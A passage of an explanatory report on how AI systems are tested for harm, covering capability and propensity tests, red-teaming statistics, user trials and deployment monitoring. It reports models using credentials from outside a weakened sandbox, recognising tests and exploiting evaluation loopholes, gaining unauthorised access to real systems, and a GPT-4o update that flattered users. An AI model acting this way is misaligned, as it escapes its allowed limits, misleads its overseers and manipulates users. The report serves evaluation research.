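Developers follow much the same steps for more serious harms. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports a test of how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training. A low score from the normal version alone could have meant either that the model was unable to do the task or that it was just reluctant. The variant proved more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

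Anthropic also tests whether models can find security flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Chance is very unlikely to explain an eight-point gap across that many flaws. But the flaws were already public, so either model may have read about some of them in training. Better evidence of ability to find new flaws comes from a security firm, which reported that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

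Some tasks are too easy to show where a model's ability ends. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, June 2026) describes testing the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, wanted a quick upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR concluded that the 38 tasks could not provide a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not carry out research projects of several weeks fully and reliably on its own. It based this judgement on past trends, information from Anthropic and its own tests, in which the model had sometimes misread subtle instructions. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is an expert judgement informed by tests rather than a measured limit.

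When tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a developer can act as though the model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The judgement can depend on a fine distinction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The distinction matters because each ability is a capability threshold.

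### Whether the tasks measure the ability

Everything so far assumes that the tasks test the right thing. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of that assumption. It is a different paper from the survey of ethics measures with almost the same title. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The researchers searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

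Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. This matters because if a model gets 80% of 300 questions right, its score has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so a rival that scores 82% may be no better.

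Bean and colleagues use the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators to illustrate a subtler problem. The exam writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score reveals little about how it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

When two experts coded the same paper for the review, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also covers conference papers, and most of the tests companies use to decide whether to release a model never appear at a conference. Those tests could be better or worse than the ones in the review.

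Even well-designed benchmarks become less useful over time. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite an analysis which found that on 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, the best models' scores had become too close to tell the models apart easily. Models may also have already seen a benchmark's questions. When researchers at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a well-known set, some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while others did about as well. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as evidence that earlier exposure had raised some scores, though other explanations are possible.

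Scores also depend on how testers format the prompt. Ulurmak and Kurban cite experiments in which small formatting changes shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points across 53 tasks. Both models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to formatting. The experiments measured ability, not safety, so Ulurmak and Kurban take them as a reason to check whether safety scores vary as much.

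Tools also change what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues say that misuse is hard to anticipate partly because a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and surrounding software. A model that cannot recall the maximum dose of a drug may be able to look it up with a search tool, so a test result from before the operator added that tool no longer describes the chatbot.

### A propensity test, step by step

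A propensity test also starts from a harm, but the testers then look for a behaviour instead of an ability. For the chatbot, the harm is that someone with an emergency stays at home, and the behaviour is a reply that plays down the symptoms.

The testers then try to match ordinary use as closely as possible. They randomly sample real emergency conversations, leaving in the spelling mistakes and apologies. They keep the operator's instructions, leave the filter on and use the normal settings. Two nurses independently score each reply against a written list of dangerous features, and a third settles any disagreement. The result is a failure rate for the kind of user in the sample. Finding out whether users would act on the replies requires separate trials with people.

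Testers also have to decide whether they are studying the model or the whole system. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Of the models compared, it helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those with both good and bad uses), but it refused malicious requests least often. A general willingness to comply could explain both results, and averaging them would have hidden the problem with refusals. These results describe the model alone, while a customer would also encounter the safeguards.

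### What 300 clean conversations show

Suppose the nurses review 300 emergency conversations with the invented chatbot and find no dangerous replies. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because a chatbot with a low failure rate will often produce no dangerous replies in 300 conversations by chance.

If the chatbot mishandles a share *p* of emergencies, the chance of no failures in 300 independent conversations is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. When *p* is 1%, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it is lower for any higher *p*. After a test with no failures, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. At a 1% rate, the chatbot would still mishandle 200 emergencies in a year with 20,000 of them.

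For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of clean conversations gives almost the same answer.

| Conversations, all without failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Mishandled emergencies a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |

The team's limit was 20 mishandled emergencies a year. To support the claim that the chatbot meets this limit, the team needs about 3,000 test conversations without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if one fails. A test of 300 conversations can barely distinguish an acceptable chatbot from an unacceptable one. A chatbot that exactly met the limit would get through 300 conversations without a failure 74% of the time, and one that mishandled 50 emergencies a year would do so 47% of the time.

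These figures also assume that each conversation is an independent draw, which is often untrue. Suppose a clinician wrote 30 cases and an AI model reworded each one ten times. If the chatbot always treats the ten versions alike, the team has only 30 independent results, and the highest plausible rate rises to 9.5%. More realistically, results for versions of the same case would be partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 300 conversations count as about 107 independent ones, and the limit becomes roughly 2.8%, or 560 mishandled emergencies a year.

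Running the test only once weakens the result in a different way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If the conversations are independent, one reply to each is enough to estimate the average failure rate, but not to find out which messages are dangerous, because a message that gets a bad reply one time in ten will pass a single trial 90% of the time. Users also ask again, and if each reply has a 1% chance of wrongly reassuring someone, a frightened person who asks five times has almost a 5% chance of reading at least one such reply. A single run also tests only one model version with one set of instructions, so the estimate doesn't cover failures caused by later changes.

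Scoring mistakes, whether by people or programs, also affect the limit. If the nurses notice only 80% of dangerous replies, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%, or 250 emergencies a year. None of these corrections helps if the sample doesn't represent real users. If staff wrote all 300 messages in tidy English, the limit applies only to people who write like the staff.

A test that finds no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in a test of 3,000, but this chatbot would produce it about once a year.

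### Red teaming and its success rates

A red team also begins with a harm, but it chooses each attempt based on how the last one went. It stops when it runs out of time, money or ideas. If it finds no problems, that result is even harder to interpret than the same result in a propensity test, because the attempts are not a random sample and the formula for 300 conversations does not apply.

Ulurmak and Kurban list what a reader needs to know to interpret such a safety test:

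- which behaviour counts as harmful
- what access the attackers have, and whether they can adapt
- how many attempts they make and when they stop
- who or what judges the replies, and how partial compliance counts
- how often the safeguards also block harmless requests
- the exact model version, instructions, settings and tools

The number of attempts allowed can change a test's reported success rate. Suppose two firms test the same chatbot and each attack has a 10% chance of working. One firm reports the share of attacks that succeed and gets 10%. The other makes ten attempts at each harmful goal, counts the goal as reached if any attempt works, and gets 65%. A manager comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become much less safe.

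Published research contains the same mistake on a larger scale. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one response per harmful request, while the new one got 392 and kept the most promising. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so comparing the two reported rates doesn't show whether the new method is better.

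Chouldechova and colleagues then gave harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, without using any attack method. Over 50 tries, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods on the same model, the best reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but much of the attacks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

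Many studies use an AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and the judge's errors can also distort the results. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen when the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system. It could identify 76% of the real successes on the first system and wrongly count 16% of the failures as successes, while on the second those rates are 90% and 30%. A study that reports only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the difference.

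Some of the requests labeled harmful are harmless. One of the 160 in the 17-method study asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would still have looked very unsafe.

These examples show that the errors can be large, and that readers often cannot correct them because papers leave out how the rate was calculated. They do not show how many published comparisons are wrong, because Chouldechova and colleagues picked them to support an argument. Company reports may give even less detail. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) rate summaries of red-team exercises as only minimally reproducible.

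### Improvised and planned red teaming

Red teaming can still be useful when it does not try to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that one of its main uses is as an existence proof, since a single transcript is enough to show that a failure is possible. The nurse did not need a protocol to notice that the chatbot plays down symptoms when a user apologises.

Improvised testing like hers is best at finding failures nobody had thought of. It cannot show how common those failures are, because she followed whatever looked interesting. Anyone can repeat her finding by sending the chatbot the same messages, but another nurse would have searched differently.

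In a planned campaign, the organisers decide beforehand which harms to look for, what kinds of attacker to imitate, how many attempts each tester gets and how to score the replies. A second team can then repeat the work on next month's version and meaningfully compare the results. However, the testers mostly find variations on what the organisers had in mind.

No published study seems to compare the two approaches directly on the same system, so how much each one overlooks is a matter of judgement. The two work well together. After the nurse's discovery, the team could take 200 emergency messages and send each one twice, with and without an apology. If the chatbot mishandles three of the plain messages and 17 of the apologetic ones, the team has a measurement of the effect that other people can repeat.

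The developer will then presumably fix the fault, and the model will pass a retest on the same 200 messages, but it may only have learned those messages. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend holding back some attacks for retesting, along with repeatable tests, open-ended searches and checks on harmless requests. For the chatbot, somebody would have to write apologies that the developer has not seen.

A red team that finds nothing should at least report how hard it looked. "Six clinicians made 1,200 attempts over three weeks and found no dangerous reply" is much more informative than "no significant issues", although neither is enough to estimate a failure rate.

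### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use, but that assumption has become less safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

Anthropic's November 2026 results for Claude Mythos 5.2 show how difficult it can be to predict a model's behaviour in real use from tests. (The more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) In one propensity test, Anthropic placed models in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of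 scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 on this test, but it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect the model without appearing in its answers, so Anthropic also examined signs of it in the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, cheema (2026) discusses these figures and criticizes Anthropic for saying little or nothing about whether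 such suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

As a rough calculation, suppose suspicion shaped the model's choices in 43% of the sandbox scenarios too, and that the model behaved perfectly in all of them. All its violations would then have come from the other 57%, where the rate would be 5.4% instead of 3.1%, still far below 39%. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement from 39% only if it had shaped the model's choices in about 92% of the scenarios. That is possible, since the audit and the sandbox are different tests, but it is more plausible that the model's behaviour improved and that 3.1% somewhat understates how often it commits violations when it isn't suspicious.

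A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes its targets are imaginary may well attack them more freely than real ones, in which case a test would overstate the risk in ordinary use.

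A search can also easily miss an incident. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which the company found later while gathering material for METR. A scan of about 481 million transcripts then found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations instead of using neat invented cases. They can also check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it does not, its suspicion matters much less. Without that check, a clean result from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence than the same result from one that does not,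 and there is no formula for calculating how much weaker.

### How mature these tests are

Capability evaluations have the clearest procedures, and anyone with access to the model can repeat those that use public tasks. But public tasks leak into training data and become too easy, while private ones are hard for outsiders to check. There is also no agreed standard for how much testers should help a model before concluding that it can't do a task. The evidence is strongest when a model succeeds, and judging that it lacks an ability still depends heavily on experts, as it did in METR's assessment of Mythos 5.

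The statistics behind propensity tests are old and reliable, and many of the common mistakes are easy to avoid. Methods for predicting behaviour in real use from test results are still immature, especially for models that may recognise a test. Such predictions are easiest to check for ordinary harms. The chatbot's operator could compare the failure rate in testing with the rate in a random sample of live conversations every month.

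Red teaming is a good way to discover failures but a poor way to measure them. Practitioners know how to plan a campaign that others can repeat, but developers still use different attackers, numbers of attempts and judges. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that covered several aspects of safety and that developers applied consistently across leading models. Until there is one, a company's attack success rate is very weak evidence of whether its model is safer than another company's.

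## Measuring effects on users and in deployment

Every test described so far ends with the model's reply, but the outcome also depends on the user. Someone asking for medical advice may leave out their main symptom, or misunderstand or ignore the answer. To measure outcomes, researchers have to study people using the system, either in an experiment or after its release.

### A trial with members of the public

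In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial run from Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

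The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot and not to the kind of person who likes using one.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The table shows where the information was lost.

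| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss occurred because people told the models too little. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The second loss occurred because people did not pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

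The control group did better at naming conditions; their odds of success were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. The groups did not differ significantly on the more important question of what to do. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time and all participants together 43.0%. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

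The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models date from 2024, and today's are much more capable, so these percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms, which would reduce the first loss. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will narrow or widen the gap between the information a model can provide and what its users learn. The participants were also calm people imagining an illness, and real fear could make them more or less careful.

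The trial's other comparisons are probably more durable. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about ImpactBench, which also relies on simulated users.

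### The number that a trial would replace

The hypothetical health chatbot in an earlier table would leave an estimated 100 people in danger each year if it ran on a public website with no emergency filter. That estimate assumes everyone who gets a good reply is safe. A user trial would replace the estimate with a measured figure.

Suppose the trial finds that 3% of people who get a good reply still stay at home. About 19,800 people a year get a good reply, so this adds 594 people, for a total of 694, almost seven times the original estimate. Suppose also that 5% of people in the control group, who use a search engine, stay at home. At that rate, 1,000 people would stay at home in the same 20,000 emergencies. The chatbot would then be far more dangerous than its test score suggested but still safer than the search engine people would otherwise use, and the operator would not know it was safer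 without the control group.

Such a trial would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 3.5% and 5%. The researchers would also have to use written scenarios, at least at first, because few ethics committees would let them experiment on people having heart attacks.

### An uplift study with novices

Trials can also measure *uplift*, which is how much more someone can achieve with an AI system than with other means. This is useful for assessing misuse, because a model that answers hard biology questions does not necessarily help a beginner do laboratory work.

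*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to language models helps people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants had the internet and the leading language models of the time, without the usual safety filters, while another 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed their work did not know each participant's group. The main outcome was whether participants completed a set of difficult laboratory tasks.

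Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models greatly hindering people or more than doubling their chance of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the low rate they saw in the internet group, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

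The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with the models as without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

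Those limits apply only to mid-2025 models used by beginners who had four hours of training with them. The study does not rule out a larger effect from current models, more experienced users, or software built around a model for this kind of work. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The study still shows why developers should not infer uplift directly from a benchmark, and why anyone reporting a null result should include its confidence interval.

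### Staged releases

A company can learn how a new version of an AI system affects users by releasing it to some of them first. In an *A/B test*, it randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, and compares the results. This is a randomised trial under real conditions, and it can be very large, but it only shows effects on the outcomes the company measures.

A staged release limits the damage from a bad update by exposing fewer people to it, but it is less good at detecting rare failures. Suppose the chatbot's operator gives an update to 5% of users for four weeks. About 77 of their conversations will describe an emergency. If the update mishandles one emergency in a hundred, the operator should expect fewer than one bad reply and may well see none. An update that mishandled twice as many would probably also go unnoticed.

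### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Common failures can also reach users if nobody measures them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. It made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that the model's answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

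Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The warning came from OpenAI's least formal check, the "vibe checks" in which experienced staff spend time talking to each new model before release. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

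The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. People often like being agreed with, so a model that had learned to win their approval by agreeing with them would naturally do well on the test.

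Monitoring after release worked much faster. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began rolling the model back fully to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By then the update had reached ChatGPT's users in general.

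OpenAI said it would change its process in several ways:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, who would give direct feedback.
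- The company would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

Here the testers' unstructured judgement caught a problem that did not show up in the metrics. It is less clear how far this result generalises. The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's account also leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that later caused no trouble. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. A company could check this by having testers write down their doubts before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

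A more systematic process might also have caught the problem. OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so a register linking each known risk to a test would have shown that sycophancy had none. The vibe checks were valuable largely because that test was missing.

### Sampling real conversations

Once a system is in use, its operator can review a random sample of conversations, which avoids relying on invented test cases that do not resemble real messages. But only 2% of the chatbot's conversations describe an emergency, so nurses who read 1,000 at random would find about 20. To review 3,000 emergencies, they would have to read 150,000 conversations.

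Nurses can review fewer conversations by sampling more heavily where emergencies are likely. Suppose the emergency filter flags 100,000 conversations a year, including 18,000 of the 20,000 emergencies. Nurses who read 1,000 flagged conversations would find about 180 emergencies. The other 2,000 emergencies are scattered among 900,000 unflagged conversations, about one in 450, and include people who describe a heart attack as an elephant sitting on the chest. The chatbot probably handles these worse than average, so reading only flagged conversations would make it look better than it is. The nurses therefore have to sample both groups and weight the results by the size of each.

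A transcript also stops when the user leaves, so it cannot show whether the person called an ambulance or reached only a recorded message on the nurse line. The operator could ask users for permission to contact them the next day, but those who came to serious harm would be the least likely to reply. Hospital records would be better evidence, if patients agreed and the hospital could match the records to conversations. Complaints are easier to collect, but like incident databases, they over-represent failures that people notice.

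### Testing the interface or the product

Outsiders usually cannot sample users' conversations with a company's chatbot, so they put their own questions to it. They can use the public app or website, or a developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of questions automatically. The developer interface is much more convenient, but it may not provide the same system that the public uses.

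A tester who reached the invented health chatbot through a developer interface that bypasses the emergency filter would find that it mishandles 1% of emergencies. On the website, where the filter is active, the rate would be 0.25%.

The same difficulty affected a test of voting information before the US midterm elections of November 2026. That June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models questions about ten states for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation. They queried five models through developer interfaces with web search turned on, and warn that these interfaces may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Meta offered no equivalent interface, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, and its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

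In English, 12% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were outdated or inaccurate and could have misled someone trying to vote. Another 16% were right about the main point but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. In Spanish, 55% of the answers were fully accurate, compared with 71% in English. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or a history of disputes, so these results are for difficult cases and are not a national average. They asked each model each question only once per language, so the differences between models are approximate.

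A company whose model scores badly through a developer interface can object that its product would have done better. Testers can settle this by sending the same questions through both on the same day, several times each. If the product does better, its safeguards are working, and the developer interface results misrepresent what voters see. If the results match, the company's objection is weak. The developer interface results matter either way, because other firms build products on it. Testers should state which route they used beside the score.

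Even a perfect test of the product measures only its answers, so these figures don't show how many people missed a deadline because of a chatbot. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project is designed to come closer to measuring such effects, with a randomised trial in one Maryland county during the November 2026 election. It studies whether a chatbot that draws on official local sources improves people's access to, understanding of and trust in election information.

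### Before-and-after comparisons

When randomisation is impossible, an operator can compare the same measure before and after a change. Suppose the rate of mishandled emergencies falls from 1% to 0.25% in the month after the operator installs the filter. The filter may have caused the drop, but the model's developer might also have released an update that month, or a winter wave of flu might have changed what people were asking about. Operators also tend to add safeguards after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever they do.

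This design is harder to use for AI products because they change often. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT had direct access to voting information compiled by Democracy Works with state and local officials. A test from June is therefore weak evidence of the answers voters received in the last two weeks of the campaign. A product can also change while keeping its name. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study for The New York Times in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave unsupported answers 37% to 56% of the time, depending on the model behind them.

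Subtracting one organisation's result from another's would also be a mistake. Suppose a second organisation had tested chatbots in October and found that 15% of the answers could mislead a voter. The increase from 12% in June would not show that quality had declined, because the two tests would probably have used different chatbots, questions and scoring rules. For a fair comparison, the same team has to repeat the same questions and record the chatbot version each time. The operator of the health chatbot could go further by running the old and new versions on the same stored conversations, which removes the effect of the season but not the effect of a change in how people behave.

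### Effects on society at large

Some possible harms affect whole institutions or markets. The health chatbot might lead people to see their family doctors less often, or it might overload the ambulance service. These effects are the hardest to measure, partly because there may be no unaffected group to use as a control.

Randomising individuals works only when one person's use of a system does not affect another's outcome. Suppose a chatbot's false alarms produce 800 needless ambulance calls a year in one region. Every patient in the region then waits a little longer, including those who have never used the chatbot. A trial that compared users with non-users would find equally long waits in both groups, and its researchers might conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

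Researchers can instead compare regions. Suppose yearly ambulance calls rise from 100,000 to 108,000 in a region that introduces the chatbot, and from 100,000 to 106,000 in a similar region without it. The difference of 2,000 is an estimate of the chatbot's effect, assuming calls would otherwise have risen equally in both regions. With only two regions, however, researchers have no good way to separate the effect from chance. A health service could get much better evidence by introducing the chatbot in 40 regions in random order. Economists could study a market in a similar way, for instance by comparing vacancies for medical receptionists in regions that get the chatbot early and regions that get it late.

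Nobody controls the order of adoption for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries with high and low use also differ in wealth, schooling and health care, any of which could explain a difference in outcomes, so this variation can't be treated as a natural experiment.

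Slow changes are also harder to attribute. If fewer people register with a family doctor over ten years, the chatbot might be responsible, but so might surgery closures, migration or longer waiting times. The model people use in the tenth year will also have little in common with the one they used in the first. People can influence the system too. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the opinions of the people who label training data feed back into what a system does.

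One partial solution is to measure how many people use a system for some purpose, measure separately how that use affects an individual, and combine the two. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked whether people in the UK used AI to learn about politics and tested how it affected their knowledge. This approach still leaves out indirect effects, such as the effect on newspapers when their readers ask a chatbot instead.

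Governments often have to decide before such evidence exists. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Early measurement helps with both problems. If the health service records ambulance waits for a year before the chatbot launches, it will at least have a baseline for later figures.

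### How mature each design is

Randomised trials have the most developed methods. Medicine has long had rules for registering a trial's plan in advance and reporting the results, and both Bean and colleagues and Hong and colleagues registered their trials. The main weakness of trials for studying AI is that they are slow. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, and Hong and colleagues took about six months to report. Companies had released newer models by then. Shorter trials, repeated with each major model, would help. So would more trials of the same question, because one study of beginners in one laboratory is a weak basis for policy.

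Staged releases are technically routine for large software companies, but there is no accepted standard for which harms to measure during one, how many people to include, or what result should stop it. Outsiders rarely see the data, and they know the ChatGPT case in such detail only because OpenAI chose to explain a public failure.

The statistics of sampling are equally well established, and any operator with access to its own conversations could start sampling them now. Methods for linking conversations to what happened to people afterwards are much less developed. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring out of their survey of unsolved problems to keep its scope manageable, so their list of open problems is incomplete.

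Before-and-after comparisons are easy to run and repeat if the tester keeps the questions, scoring and route of access fixed. They are weak evidence of cause on their own, particularly for a product that its developer updates every few weeks. Studies of institutions and markets can use good methods from economics and public health. Those methods need comparable places that adopt a system at different times and reliable records from before it arrived, but researchers have neither for most society-wide effects of AI.

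## Estimating how likely and how severe harm is

Most tests and trials measure one step on the way to harm, such as how often the invented health chatbot mishandles an emergency or how many users follow its advice. Estimating how many people it will injure in a year requires combining those measurements and filling the gaps with judgement. Methods for this range from a coloured grid that a team can complete in an afternoon to computer models that need thousands of estimates.

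### Risk matrices and their faults

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The team puts each harm in a square, and the square's colour, usually green, amber or red, shows how urgently the harm needs attention. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), people like matrices because they are simple, have colours that everyone understands, and seem to have worked for decades. They are especially popular where there is little or no data.

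The faults come from sorting numbers into bands. Suppose the chatbot's team uses a matrix with two bands for likelihood and two for severity. A harm is red if it falls in the upper band for both, amber if it does so for only one, and green otherwise.

| | Strokes treated late | Kidney infections treated late |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed a year (upper band: 10 or more) | 9 | 11 |
| Days in hospital each (upper band: 10 or more) | 50 | 11 |
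| Total days in hospital | 450 | 121 |
| Colour | Amber | Red |

The strokes cause almost four times as many days in hospital, but the team would deal with the kidney infections first. A harm that put 1,000 people in hospital for 100 days each would also be red, although it would cause more than 800 times as many days in hospital as the kidney infections. This loss of detail is called *range compression*. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of 30 papers that use matrices in the oil and gas industry, lists it alongside *centering bias*, the tendency to avoid the highest and lowest bands.

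More bands would reduce these errors but not remove them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* credits Anthony Cox with proving that a matrix can be worse than ordering risks at random. This can happen when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe, a common pattern. The multiplied scores in FMEA have a related weakness.

A matrix is still a convenient way to show a manager forty harms on one page. The team should write its estimated numbers beside the colours and use those numbers to decide which harm to address first.

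### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

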